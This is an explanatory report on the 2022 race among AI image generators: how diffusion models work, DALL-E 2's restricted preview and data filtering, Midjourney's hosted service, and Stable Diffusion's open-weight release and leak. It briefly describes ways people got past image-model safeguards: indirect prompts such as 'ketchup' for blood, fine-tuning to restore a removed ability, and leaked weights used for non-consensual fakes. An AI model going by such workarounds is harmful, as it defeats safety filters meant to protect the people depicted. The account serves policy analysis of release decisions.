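# The 2022 race among AI image generators: from DALL-E 2's restricted preview to Stable Diffusion's open release

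## How image generators worked and were released before April 2022

In 2022, AI systems that turn a written description into a realistic picture went from a restricted preview to software that people could run at home. In April, OpenAI, the company that later launched ChatGPT, opened DALL-E 2 to a small group of approved users. Midjourney, a small company whose generator ran through the chat service Discord, opened to everyone in July, and the start-up Stability AI published Stable Diffusion for download in August. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in late September. By then, more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day with DALL-E, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Within months of Stable Diffusion's release, online communities had formed to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025),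 in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, treat the episode as a precedent for AI video, and it is equally relevant to how developers should release systems that could do greater harm.

| 2022 | Event | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI previews DALL-E 2 | Approved artists, researchers and other invited users |
| July | Midjourney opens its test version | Anyone with a Discord account |
| July | OpenAI starts a paid test version of DALL-E 2 | People admitted from a waiting list, eventually over a million |
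| August | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion | Anyone with a suitable computer |
| September | OpenAI drops the waiting list | Anyone who signs up |
| November | OpenAI lets other companies build DALL-E 2 into their products | Software developers |
| November | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained on data filtered for sexual images | Anyone with a suitable computer |

### Making a picture out of noise

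DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are both diffusion models. They generate an image by removing noise step by step, guided by a text description. The idea dates from 2015, but *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) first showed that it could produce high-quality images.

Training begins with a real image, which a computer holds as a grid of numbers for the red, green and blue at each point. The trainers mix in random noise, like the static on an untuned television, in amounts that grow over 1,000 steps until almost nothing of the image remains. The arithmetic of this kind of noise lets them jump straight to any step:

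noisy image = √a × original image + √(1 − a) × random noise

Here *a* falls from 0.9999 at the first step to nearly zero at the last. On the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the multipliers at step 500 are about 0.28 for the image and 0.96 for the noise. A neural network receives the noisy image and the step number, and predicts the noise that was added. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, over many images and randomly chosen steps.

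To generate a picture, the program reverses this process. It fills a grid with pure noise, has the network predict what part of it is noise, subtracts a little of that prediction, adds a smaller amount of new noise, and repeats. After 1,000 rounds, a picture is left. There was no original image under the noise, so everything in the picture comes from patterns the network learned in training. A different starting grid gives a different picture.

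The model of 2020 took no written instructions. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, a paper from OpenAI, set out the method of steering by text that matters most here. A second network turns the caption into numbers, which feed into the denoising network at every step. On its own this steers the picture only loosely, so the researchers exaggerated the caption's effect. In a last round of training they blanked out one caption in five, which taught the same network to predict noise with or without a description. During generation the program makes both predictions and stretches the gap between them:

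guided prediction = prediction without caption + s × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

With *s* at 1, the formula returns the ordinary captioned prediction. Higher values make the picture match the description more closely but reduce variety, and the researchers chose 3 for their comparisons. Human judges preferred the results to those of OpenAI's first DALL-E 87% of the time for realism and 69% for fit with the caption.

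### Compression, and why a home graphics card became enough

Processing every pixel of a large image takes a lot of computation. Nichol and colleagues reduced the computation by generating a 64 × 64 pixel image and enlarging it with a second diffusion model, but one image still took 15 seconds on an A100, a data-centre processor. Few university groups could afford to train the strongest diffusion models. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that the strongest earlier models had taken 150 to 1,000 days of a single data-centre processor's time to train.

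"High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" presented a method, developed at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, for reducing the computation that diffusion models need. Most of the data in a digital image describes detail no viewer would notice, so the researchers first trained a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an image into a much smaller grid, called a latent, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. The diffusion model works only on the small grid, and the decoder runs once, at the end, to turn the result into a picture.

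In the setting that Stable Diffusion later used, the encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8. A 512 by 512 pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. The encoder compresses it to a 64 by 64 grid with four values per point, or 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer.

To find out how much to compress images, Rombach and colleagues trained models with shrinking factors from 1 (no compression) to 32, each with the same computing budget on one processor. With little or no compression, the models learned slowly, and at 32 the encoder threw away detail that the decoder could not restore. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well.

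Shrinking the grid 48-fold speeds up generation by less than 48 times, because much of the computation depends on the network's own size. In a test of filling in missing parts of images, a version with a milder compression factor of 4 trained about three times as fast as the uncompressed one and produced 512-point images nearly five times as fast. Memory mattered at least as much for home users, because a gaming card has far less of it than a data-centre processor, and a smaller grid reduces the intermediate results that a network must keep in memory. The network could also be smaller. The group's text-to-image model had 1.45 billion adjustable numbers, compared with about 5 billion in GLIDE's two stages, and scored almost the same on a standard measure of image quality.

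The group published its trained models, though its paper warned that cheaper generation would make manipulated images easier to create and spread, and that deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) disproportionately harm women.

### Weights, hosted services and downloads

A model's weights are the adjustable numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples and costs a tiny fraction as much as the original training. The developer's main decision in releasing a model is therefore whether to share the weights.

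In a hosted service, the model's weights stay on the owner's servers. Users send in a description and get a picture back. The owner can add safety filters (separate software that blocks certain requests or results), log each user's requests, limit how many pictures each person makes, ban people, and fix a fault for everyone at once. An owner who admits only invited or approved users runs a restricted preview. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download. A licence may forbid some uses, but the developer cannot see what people do with their copies, take the copies back, or stop users from removing the safety filter.

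*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from systems that nobody outside the developer can access to systems published in full, including their training data. As systems become more open, misuse becomes harder to control, but outsiders can examine the systems more closely. Solaiman, who worked at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, lists the concentration of power in a few rich companies among the drawbacks of keeping systems closed. She also doubts that a developer can share weights with approved people only, since researchers share files with each other.

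She also observed that ordinary consumer hardware usually cannot run large models, so publishing their weights mostly helps institutions that own big computers. Latent diffusion therefore mattered for release policy as well as for engineering, because compression was about to remove that barrier for image generators.

### What was already public by March 2022

OpenAI made several of the parts that others used to build open image generators. In January 2021, when it announced the first DALL-E, it also published CLIP, a network that scores how well text fits an image. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the training task as picking out which of 32,768 text snippets had accompanied an image from the web. The company released the code and the weights, but not the 400 million pairs of images and captions used for training.

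CLIP cannot make pictures, but it can guide a generator by measuring how closely a picture matches a text. Katherine Crowson, a member of the volunteer research group EleutherAI, combined it with VQGAN, a public image generator by three people who later co-wrote the latent diffusion paper. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that starts from random values and adjusts the generator's input about 400 times, each time to reduce the distance CLIP measures between the picture and the text. The method needed no training and ran in under 11 gigabytes of graphics memory. One picture took just under four minutes on a 2018 gaming card.

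Crowson put VQGAN-CLIP online in April 2021, a year before DALL-E 2. More than a dozen commercial apps adopted it, and people used those apps over 10 million times. Crowson and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission to study DALL-E and the full GLIDE model, but OpenAI refused, so they compared VQGAN-CLIP's pictures with those of small public stand-ins. Human raters gave VQGAN-CLIP 4.6 out of 5, against 3.3 for the best alternative. The test used stand-ins and twelve prompts that the team chose, so it is weak evidence of how VQGAN-CLIP compared with OpenAI's unreleased systems. The usage figures are better evidence of demand, since they show that many people wanted such tools before any company offered a good one.

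In December 2021, OpenAI published the weights of a small version of GLIDE, less than a tenth the size of the full model. It withheld the full model, arguing that release without safeguards would greatly reduce the skill needed to make convincing disinformation or deepfakes. Before training the small version, its researchers removed images of people from the data, along with many violent images and hate symbols. This is called training-data filtering, and a model trained without images of people should be unable to generate them. When the researchers tested the small model with hostile prompts, it produced no recognisable humans.

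The GLIDE paper also tested the small model in combination with other public tools. Paired with the original CLIP, which had learned from unfiltered data, the model produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The same CLIP worked about as well with a diffusion model that was already public, so releasing the small model seemed to add little risk. This comparison was an early attempt to measure an image generator's marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

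The test did not cover fine-tuning. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) reports that by the end of March 2022 Clay Mullis, an outside developer, had trained the small GLIDE model further on public images and got it to draw people again. It gives no measure of how good the people looked. Still, one person had at least partly reversed the main safeguard on a published model in little more than three months.

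The public images came from LAION, a volunteer organisation that collects training data. Its largest collection, LAION-5B, appeared on 31 March 2022 with 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) searched web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, for images with alt-text, the short description that a web page carries for readers who cannot see the picture. They found about 50 billion candidates, many with text unrelated to the image. They used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each text matched its image and discarded the poor matches, some 90% of the total. LAION distributes the web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves.

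Until then, only large companies had data on this scale. CLIP's own training set had 400 million pairs, and Google's private collections for two similar models had 1.8 billion and 6.6 billion. LAION-5B was more than 20 times larger than any other public set of English captions. Stability AI helped pay for the computing.

An automatic classifier flagged about 3% of the images, roughly 175 million, as pornographic or sexualised. LAION tagged them but left them in, reasoning that research on cleaning such datasets needs the bad examples and that each user could choose what to exclude. It tried to remove illegal images with CLIP, but researchers later found child sexual abuse material in the collection. Beaumont warned in the announcement that the data were "uncurated" and advised against building finished products on them. People who trained models on the data did not have to follow this advice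 or use the tags to exclude sexual images.

When OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in April 2022, a group with money for computing could already download billions of captioned images, trained models to start from, and the code for a method that ran on modest hardware. Restricting access to DALL-E 2 could not stop others from building a comparable generator.

### GPT-2 and the first DALL-E

OpenAI had faced a similar problem with text three years earlier. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of writing from the internet, and announced that the company would hold back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". Over the next nine months, OpenAI published four versions of increasing size. It came to call this approach staged release, which meant widening access step by step while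 watching for misuse. MIT Technology Review reported that the February version was 8% of the full model's size and the next about a quarter. The August version had 774 million weights, about half of the full model's 1.5 billion. Universities studied the larger models in the meantime, and OpenAI wrote that their findings, or misuse of the August version, could still change its plan to publish the full model. It published the full model in November.

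By August, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the complete GPT-2 model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of the company's report. Some of these groups also chose to stage their releases. OpenAI reported finding no malicious use of the versions then available, but its partners' research suggested that readers found the model's output about as credible as *New York Times* articles.

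People disagreed from the start about whether OpenAI's caution was warranted. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching group fast.ai, presented the case for release, though its author stopped short of calling OpenAI's decision wrong. Other critics suspected a publicity stunt.

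In 2025, six years after GPT-2's release, OpenAI described its handling of the model as excessively cautious, and said the caution came from a time when it expected powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had taken part in the original discussions, denied that this expectation had played a role and said that many security experts had thanked the company for going slowly (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

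The absence of misuse in 2019 doesn't establish whether GPT-2 was harmless or its careful release worked, because either would explain it. The replications are more informative, as they show that one developer could delay access to such a model by some months by holding it back. After that, the outcome depended on whether everyone else able to build it also showed restraint.

OpenAI was stricter with images. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) presented the first version of the model that January, only as a demonstration. The model was related to the text model GPT-3 and had 12 billion weights. It produced an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence, rather than by diffusion. Visitors to the page could browse sample pictures, which OpenAI had selected by generating 512 for each caption and keeping the 32 that CLIP scored highest. OpenAI never opened the model to the public.

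Other large developers were also becoming less open. Solaiman charted the release of generative systems from 2018 to 2022 and found that openness was common until GPT-2 and much rarer afterwards, especially for big companies' most capable systems. Most of the systems still released in full came from smaller groups founded on a belief in openness.

### Fakes before 2022

In this report, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones where the law covers them.

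Faked sexual images existed long before diffusion models. Kamachee and colleagues write that skilled users of image editors such as Photoshop could put one person's face on another's body, and that AI tools for making such fakes became notably easier to find from 2017 onward. These tools included nudification services, apps or sites that turn a clothed photograph into a fake nude. Internet communities devoted to synthetic pornography wrote and shared much of the software.

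In their account, some mixture of the need for skill and time, inflexibility and uneven realism limited these methods. A convincing Photoshop fake took experience and hours of work. The AI tools relied mostly on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. These networks were unstable to train and handled descriptions that combined several things badly, and many of their pictures were plainly artificial. VQGAN-CLIP accepted any description, but good results took patience with the wording, and the pictures had a smeared, dreamlike look that made them recognizably artificial. Its creators had not been aiming for photorealism. In early 2022, someone who wanted a believable sexual image of a particular private person, in a scene of their own choosing, still needed an expert's skill or a good deal of luck.

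## April to July 2022: OpenAI restricts access to DALL-E 2

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. At first only about 400 people could use it, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). They were OpenAI employees and board members, plus academics and artists the company had picked, and none of them could use the pictures commercially. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped to launch a product that summer, but the company's researchers wanted to investigate the risks first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI DALLE 2 text to image generator shows AI could transform design*.

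### What DALL-E 2 added

DALL-E 2 produced sharper and more realistic pictures than the first DALL-E. In comparisons of the two, evaluators preferred the new model 88.8% of the time for realism and 71.7% for matching the caption, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*. GLIDE had beaten the first DALL-E by similar margins in December 2021, but OpenAI had never let the public try the full version of GLIDE.

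*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh et al., 2022) compared a research version of DALL-E 2 with GLIDE. Human judges preferred DALL-E 2's picture for realism 48.9% of the time, which is within the margin of error of a tie, and for fit with the caption 45.3% of the time. Its clear advantage was variety. When judges compared two grids of pictures, they found DALL-E 2's more diverse 70.5% of the time. Much of the quality that surprised people in April had therefore existed inside OpenAI, in GLIDE, for at least four months.

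The variety came from splitting the work between two networks. CLIP, the network that OpenAI had published in 2021, turns any picture or caption into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a picture and a caption that belong together get similar lists. In DALL-E 2, a network called the prior reads the caption and generates the embedding of a picture that would suit it. A second network, the decoder, is a diffusion model adapted from GLIDE. It turns that embedding into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and two smaller diffusion models enlarge the result to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side. With *y* for the caption, *z* for the image embedding and *x* for the finished picture, the researchers wrote this as:

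P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) × P(z | y)

The right-hand term is the prior, which samples a plausible embedding for the caption. The term before it is the decoder, which generates a picture that matches the embedding. Many embeddings suit a caption such as "a vase of roses", and each run of the prior picks one, which settles the main content of the scene. In GLIDE, turning up the guidance, which exaggerates the caption's effect, made pictures more realistic but pushed them all towards the same camera angle and colours. In DALL-E 2, the embedding had already fixed the content, so the researchers could turn up the guidance to improve light and shadow without losing variety.

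Embeddings also made it easy to work from existing pictures. A user could ask for variations on an image, and the researchers could blend two images or shift one from "a photo of a cat" towards "an anime drawing". The version OpenAI offered to users could also repaint part of a picture. These functions were useful to designers, but they also let someone start from a photograph of a real person.

The model still made frequent mistakes. Ramesh and colleagues found that it mixed up which colour belonged to which object, could barely spell, and lost detail in busy scenes. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tested it on fourteen deliberately difficult prompts, asking for ten pictures each time. For five of the prompts, at least one picture met the whole request, but no prompt produced ten correct pictures.

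### Filtering the training data

OpenAI's first safeguard was to filter sexual and violent images out of the training data, in case a request got past every later check. According to its post on the method, OpenAI built two classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, and ran them over hundreds of millions of pictures.

The staff first defined each forbidden category and collected a few hundred images that fitted it and a few hundred that did not. To reduce the classifiers' false alarms, people then checked images the classifiers had marked as sexual or violent and corrected the errors. To find images the classifiers were missing, the staff trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which forbidden images those versions tended to miss, and searched the full collection for similar ones.

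For the final pass, OpenAI set the classifiers to catch nearly all the bad images, even if that meant discarding many harmless ones. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the discarded images broke no rule. OpenAI reasoned that it could always add abilities to a model later, but that removing them would be much harder. An outside developer had already restored an ability that OpenAI had removed, by training the published small GLIDE model to draw people again. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same to DALL-E 2, because OpenAI did not release the weights.

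To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and less graphic material when prompted for it, but it also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced mostly images of men, and the filtered model produced almost only images of men.

OpenAI suspected two causes. Pictures of women on the internet may more often be sexualised, so a filter for sexual content removes more of them, and the classifiers may also have been biased. OpenAI checked the captions in the full dataset and found that filtering had cut the number containing "woman" by 14% and the number containing "man" by 6%, making "woman" about 9% rarer relative to "man".

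OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight during training. In its example, half the pictures in a collection show cats and half show dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the weight of each dog picture restores the balance.

OpenAI did not want to choose the categories by hand, so it trained another classifier to guess whether a given picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, showing it equal numbers from each. The guess gives the weight:

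weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier puts the chance of "unfiltered" at 0.8, the weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, since pictures of that sort are four times as common in the original data as in the filtered data. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier crude, because a powerful one would have learned the filter's own rule instead of the broad types of picture that the filter had thinned out. The explicit images stayed out of the training data, and the harmless pictures most like them had more influence on training.

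After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with the new weights, its images for the prompts that had shown the problem became much closer to the unfiltered model's. Reweighting only undid the skew that filtering had added, so the model kept any bias in the original data. OpenAI later loosened the broad filters for its next model, partly to reduce the bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

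In a separate step, OpenAI cleaned the training data to keep the model from copying images in it. Earlier internal models had sometimes reproduced a training image almost exactly, which raised copyright concerns and, when the image showed a person, privacy concerns. OpenAI generated images for 50,000 captions from the training data and found a few hundred copies, nearly all of them simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the dataset. Removing near-duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter. Human judges slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller dataset, and OpenAI found no copies when it repeated the search.

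### Testers, filters and bans

In February 2022, two months before the announcement, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2 and ways to abuse it. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told KQED, a public radio station, that the researchers came from universities and civil society groups and considered disinformation, bias, violence and harmful imagery involving children. One of the researchers' main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and Vox credits OpenAI with following it. By contrast, OpenAI had let some businesses use its text model GPT-3 while scholars were still testing it for bias.

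Users had to accept a content policy that banned violent, adult and political images, among others. OpenAI ran safety filters on the text of each request and on any picture a user uploaded. It also used automated systems and human reviewers to detect violations, and closed the accounts of people it caught.

OpenAI tightened its rules on faces during the preview. In May, it still relied partly on users' cooperation, asking them not to share realistic pictures that included faces. By July, it had begun rejecting uploads that contained realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of celebrities and politicians, according to its post on bias and safety.

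In the same post, OpenAI said that DALL-E 2 would now return a wider range of people when a user asked for, say, "a firefighter" without giving a race or gender. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Researchers noticed that the service seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to users' requests without telling them, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database. OpenAI could apply the change to every user only because it hosted the service itself.

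OpenAI knew that users could word their prompts to get around some of these measures. Its risk document, *DALL·E 2 Preview: Risks and Limitations*, by Pamela Mishkin and four colleagues, gave the example of asking for ketchup to get something that looks like blood. A text filter would not block a request for ketchup. Filtering the training data and checking the finished pictures could catch some of what the text filter missed.

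### From 400 users to a million invitations

Early users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May, according to *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022). OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list and hoped to admit people faster as it learned more. At 1,000 a week, admitting a million people would have taken about 19 years.

On 20 July OpenAI announced that it would invite a million people from the waiting list to a paid test version. According to Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022), each new user received 50 free credits to start and 15 more each month, and one credit bought three or four pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* pointed to improved filters, the change to pictures of people, and continued monitoring. The waiting list lasted until September.

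OpenAI attributed the wider access to growing confidence in its safeguards. It was also under pressure from competitors. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox in the spring that some colleagues had been eager to show the model "because they were seeing that others were catching up". Tech Brew noted that pictures from an outside developer's much weaker imitation had already gone viral in June, and Midjourney opened to everyone in July. It is unclear from the public statements how much each reason influenced the jump from thousands of new users to a million.

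### What OpenAI foresaw about imitation

OpenAI wrote in its risk document, quoted by Vox, that even if the DALL-E 2 preview did no direct harm, its demonstration of the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics".

Later that year, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew blamed both companies for the harm that followed and complained that OpenAI's risk document had almost nothing on imitators. They quoted only a remark that DALL-E 2 might "accelerate both the positive and negative uses" of generated images, and later wrote that the document did not mention copying at all. The sentence in Vox shows that this last claim goes too far, since OpenAI had named the mechanism they were worried about. Their complaint about depth is fairer, because neither quotation indicates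 how soon a rival might appear, whether it would have similar safeguards, or what OpenAI might do to slow one down.

Casper and colleagues also argued that OpenAI had helped imitators by publishing so much about its method. The paper by Ramesh and colleagues gives the size of every network, the number of training steps and the learning rates for the research version. It only briefly describes the production version, which used a modified design, longer training and a larger dataset.

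The paper may not have helped other developers much, however, because OpenAI was also borrowing techniques from them. Ramesh and colleagues trained their enlarging networks on small crops of images to save computation, a practice they took from Rombach and colleagues, whose compression method and trained models were already public. DALL-E 2 probably mattered more to other developers because it showed that such pictures were possible and that the public badly wanted them. Casper and colleagues report that Stability AI named it as a main inspiration. If so, the sample pictures could have prompted much of the imitation even without the paper.

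### Google and Meta hold back

OpenAI was right that others were catching up. Michigan Public (2022) listed Google, Amazon and Facebook among the companies building tools on similar systems. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had a model called Make-A-Scene, which took a rough sketch along with the caption. Ramesh and colleagues reported that it scored 11.84 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 10.87 for DALL-E 2 and 12.89 for GLIDE. Meta presented Make-A-Scene as a research concept and let employees and a few artists try it, but did not open it to the public.

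Google announced Imagen in May and Parti in June. Imagen had a simpler design than DALL-E 2 and used T5-XXL, a very large language model that Google had already trained, to interpret the caption, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains. Parti built its pictures piece by piece, as the first DALL-E had. Google published papers and sample pictures for both but released neither model. Its main reasons were that people could misuse such a generator and that the training data, largely from the web, contained pornography, racist language and social stereotypes that the models had partly absorbed. For Imagen, Google had used an earlier LAION collection along with its own data. It said it would not release Parti without further safeguards.

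OpenAI and Google agreed on the dangers but drew different conclusions. OpenAI thought it needed real users to find the problems, and Brundage defended the preview by saying "there's a lot you can't predict". Google judged that the known problems were reason enough to wait. Both companies kept their weights private. By July, the large companies that had built the strongest generators were all restricting them in some way. Smaller developers, who could now afford to train their own models, were not bound by these restrictions.

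### Did the restrictions work for DALL-E 2?

The best figures from the preview come from Jang, who reported that fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. If users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags and about 450 confirmed violations. The totals would be lower if users left some images on the site. Some forbidden images evidently got through the filters, though OpenAI detected only a small number.

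These numbers are weak evidence about NCII in particular, because the content policy also covered violence and politics, and Jang did not say how many violations were of each kind. OpenAI was also reporting on its own product and could count only the violations its systems detected. The users were an unusually safe group, since OpenAI had chosen many of them and could close their accounts.

Casper and colleagues, who were outside OpenAI and had no wish to flatter it, wrote that the safeguards seemed to have been "very successful" at preventing offensive content. They knew of no clear case of DALL-E 2 producing anything particularly offensive. They had seen Reddit posts by people who tried to make pornography with indirect requests such as "transparent swimsuit", failed, and often lost their accounts. These posts are anecdotal, and anyone who succeeded in making a sexual image of a real person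 would have had good reason to keep quiet.

The timing weakens the evidence further. OpenAI invited its million users on 20 July, and Stability AI published Stable Diffusion about a month later. People who wanted sexual images could then run a model at home without filters or monitoring, so they had little reason to keep trying to get around DALL-E 2's safeguards. A low rate of abuse after August could mean that the safeguards worked or that the most determined users had switched to other models.

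The design of the service is firmer evidence that the restrictions made NCII difficult. To make a convincing fake of a private person, a user has to give the model that person's face. DALL-E 2 users could not fine-tune the model on photographs of the person because they did not have the weights, and from the summer OpenAI rejected uploads that contained a realistic face. A user who got a photograph past that check would still have had a model trained on very little sexual imagery, and OpenAI could trace and close the user's account.

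## July and August 2022: Midjourney opens to all and Stable Diffusion becomes downloadable

In July and August 2022, two companies much smaller than OpenAI opened their image generators to the public. Midjourney ran a hosted service, while Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion for download.

### Midjourney opens inside a chat service

David Holz ran Leap Motion until 2021 and founded Midjourney after leaving. According to XinReality, a wiki on virtual reality, Midjourney began an invitation-only test around early March 2022, about a month before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. On the night of Monday, 11 July, Holz told Midjourney's Discord members that the company would try to let everyone in for 24 hours, without knowing whether its machines could cope. By Wednesday, anyone could sign up, according to Vice's *Inside Midjourney, The Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E*.

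Midjourney users typed a description into a Discord channel, and a bot replied with pictures that they could enlarge or vary. After a limited number of free images, they paid $10 a month for 200 images or $30 a month for as many as they liked.

A small team could now afford to build a popular image generator. Midjourney had about ten employees and no outside investors, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney CEO*. Holz said it was already profitable, with several hundred thousand customers making millions of images a day on about 10,000 servers. A training run cost around $50,000, and a finished model took 3 to 20 runs, for a total of $150,000 to $1 million.

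Midjourney's rules banned adult content, gore and "offensive images of celebrities or public figures". Vice found few protections beyond automatic blocking of certain keywords. The service accepted the names of real people, and Vice's reporter used it to make pictures of the footballer Megan Rapinoe. OpenAI was by then rejecting attempts to create celebrities' likenesses. Midjourney had also published nothing about its training data.

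Holz also decided which political figures people could depict. Users could make pictures of Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin but not of Xi Jinping, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Techdirt. "We just want to minimize drama," Holz wrote on Discord in 2022. He would not publish the full list of restricted terms.

Midjourney's controls were cruder than OpenAI's, but its users could not remove them. Midjourney's later rules covered pictures made in private as well as in shared channels, and people who broke them could lose access. Pictures were public by default, as TIME (2025) noted, so most users worked in view of others. The model was tuned for artistic images and was less photorealistic than DALL-E 2, so it was probably a poor tool for faking a photograph of a private person.

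Midjourney never published its weights, yet it reportedly made $300 million in 2024. Holz said that if ten million people wanted to use a hosted service like Midjourney, "there actually aren't enough computers". Stable Diffusion avoided that limit by running on computers that people already owned.

### Who built Stable Diffusion and who paid

Two of the researchers behind latent diffusion, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, led the work on Stable Diffusion. Rombach was at LMU Munich, and Esser had moved to Runway, which makes AI tools for video editing. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, they had help from EleutherAI, LAION and Stability's team. That team included Katherine Crowson, who had made VQGAN-CLIP and was now the company's lead developer of generative AI.

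Stability AI supplied the computing power for Stable Diffusion. Emad Mostaque, a former hedge-fund analyst, backed the company partly with his own fortune and wanted it to fund open research, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022). The company had also helped fund LAION-5B, the dataset that supplied the training images.

Stability AI announced that it had trained the model over the previous month on its cluster of 4,000 A100 processors. The model card, which describes how the model was built and what its limits are, lists only 256 because training used only part of the cluster. Mostaque later put the total at 150,000 processor-hours, or about $600,000 at market prices. On 256 processors, that would take a little over 24 days, which is consistent with the month the company reported.

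The sum was within Midjourney's range of $150,000 to $1 million, although neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

### What the model learned from

Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, published the model card along with the code and licence. It describes four stages of training for version 1.4, the version recommended to the public:

| Training steps | Images used |
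|---|---|
| 237,000 | LAION's English-captioned collection, at 256 by 256 pixels |
| 194,000 | 170 million high-resolution images, at 512 by 512 pixels |
| 515,000 | Images with a high predicted score for beauty, at 512 by 512 pixels |
| 225,000 | The same attractive images, with one caption in ten left blank |

As in GLIDE, the blank captions in the last stage let the program exaggerate a description's effect. The beauty scores came from a program that LAION had built on OpenAI's CLIP, using early Stable Diffusion testers' ratings of pictures.

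For the last two stages, the team also left out small images and those that probably had a watermark. It applied no filter for sexual content. The model card warned that the data contained adult material and that the model was unfit for use in products without further safety measures. OpenAI had removed sexual and violent images before training DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion's training data included such images, so users could generate nudes without training the model further.

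The team didn't remove duplicate images either, and found that the model had partly memorised some of the repeated images. The card also warned that the model's social biases were strong enough to require viewer discretion whatever the user asked for.

Stable Diffusion version 1 also used CLIP, which OpenAI had released publicly. CLIP's text encoder turned each prompt into numbers that guided the removal of noise, and the safety filter used CLIP to check the finished images.

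The finished model was a file of about 4.2 gigabytes (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), or roughly a billion weights at four bytes each. LAION's English-captioned collection held 2.3 billion images, so the file had less than two bytes per image. The model could therefore keep general patterns from most images but not copies of them, although it did memorise some duplicated images.

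At launch, Stable Diffusion needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. Many gaming cards had that much. On a suitable card, generating a 512-by-512-pixel image took a few seconds.

### Twelve days from researchers to everyone

Stability AI first ran Stable Diffusion as a hosted test on Discord, admitting people in waves. Testers were posting results on Twitter by 7 August. The company soon counted more than 10,000 testers, who were making 1.7 million images a day.

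On 10 August, Kirn reported in *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release* (2022) that Stable Diffusion's code had gone public that day and that researchers could begin applying for the weights. Just over a thousand researchers got access that week, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Their licence allowed only research use and barred them from sharing the weights.

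Someone leaked the weights before the public release, but accounts of the date differ. Casper and colleagues put the leak "a few days" before 22 August. The AI Incident Database lists an incident, dated 17 August, in which users of the anonymous forum 4chan made fake pornography of celebrities with the leaked model, though it relies on a single report. Solaiman places the leak 12 days after Stability AI first offered hosted access.

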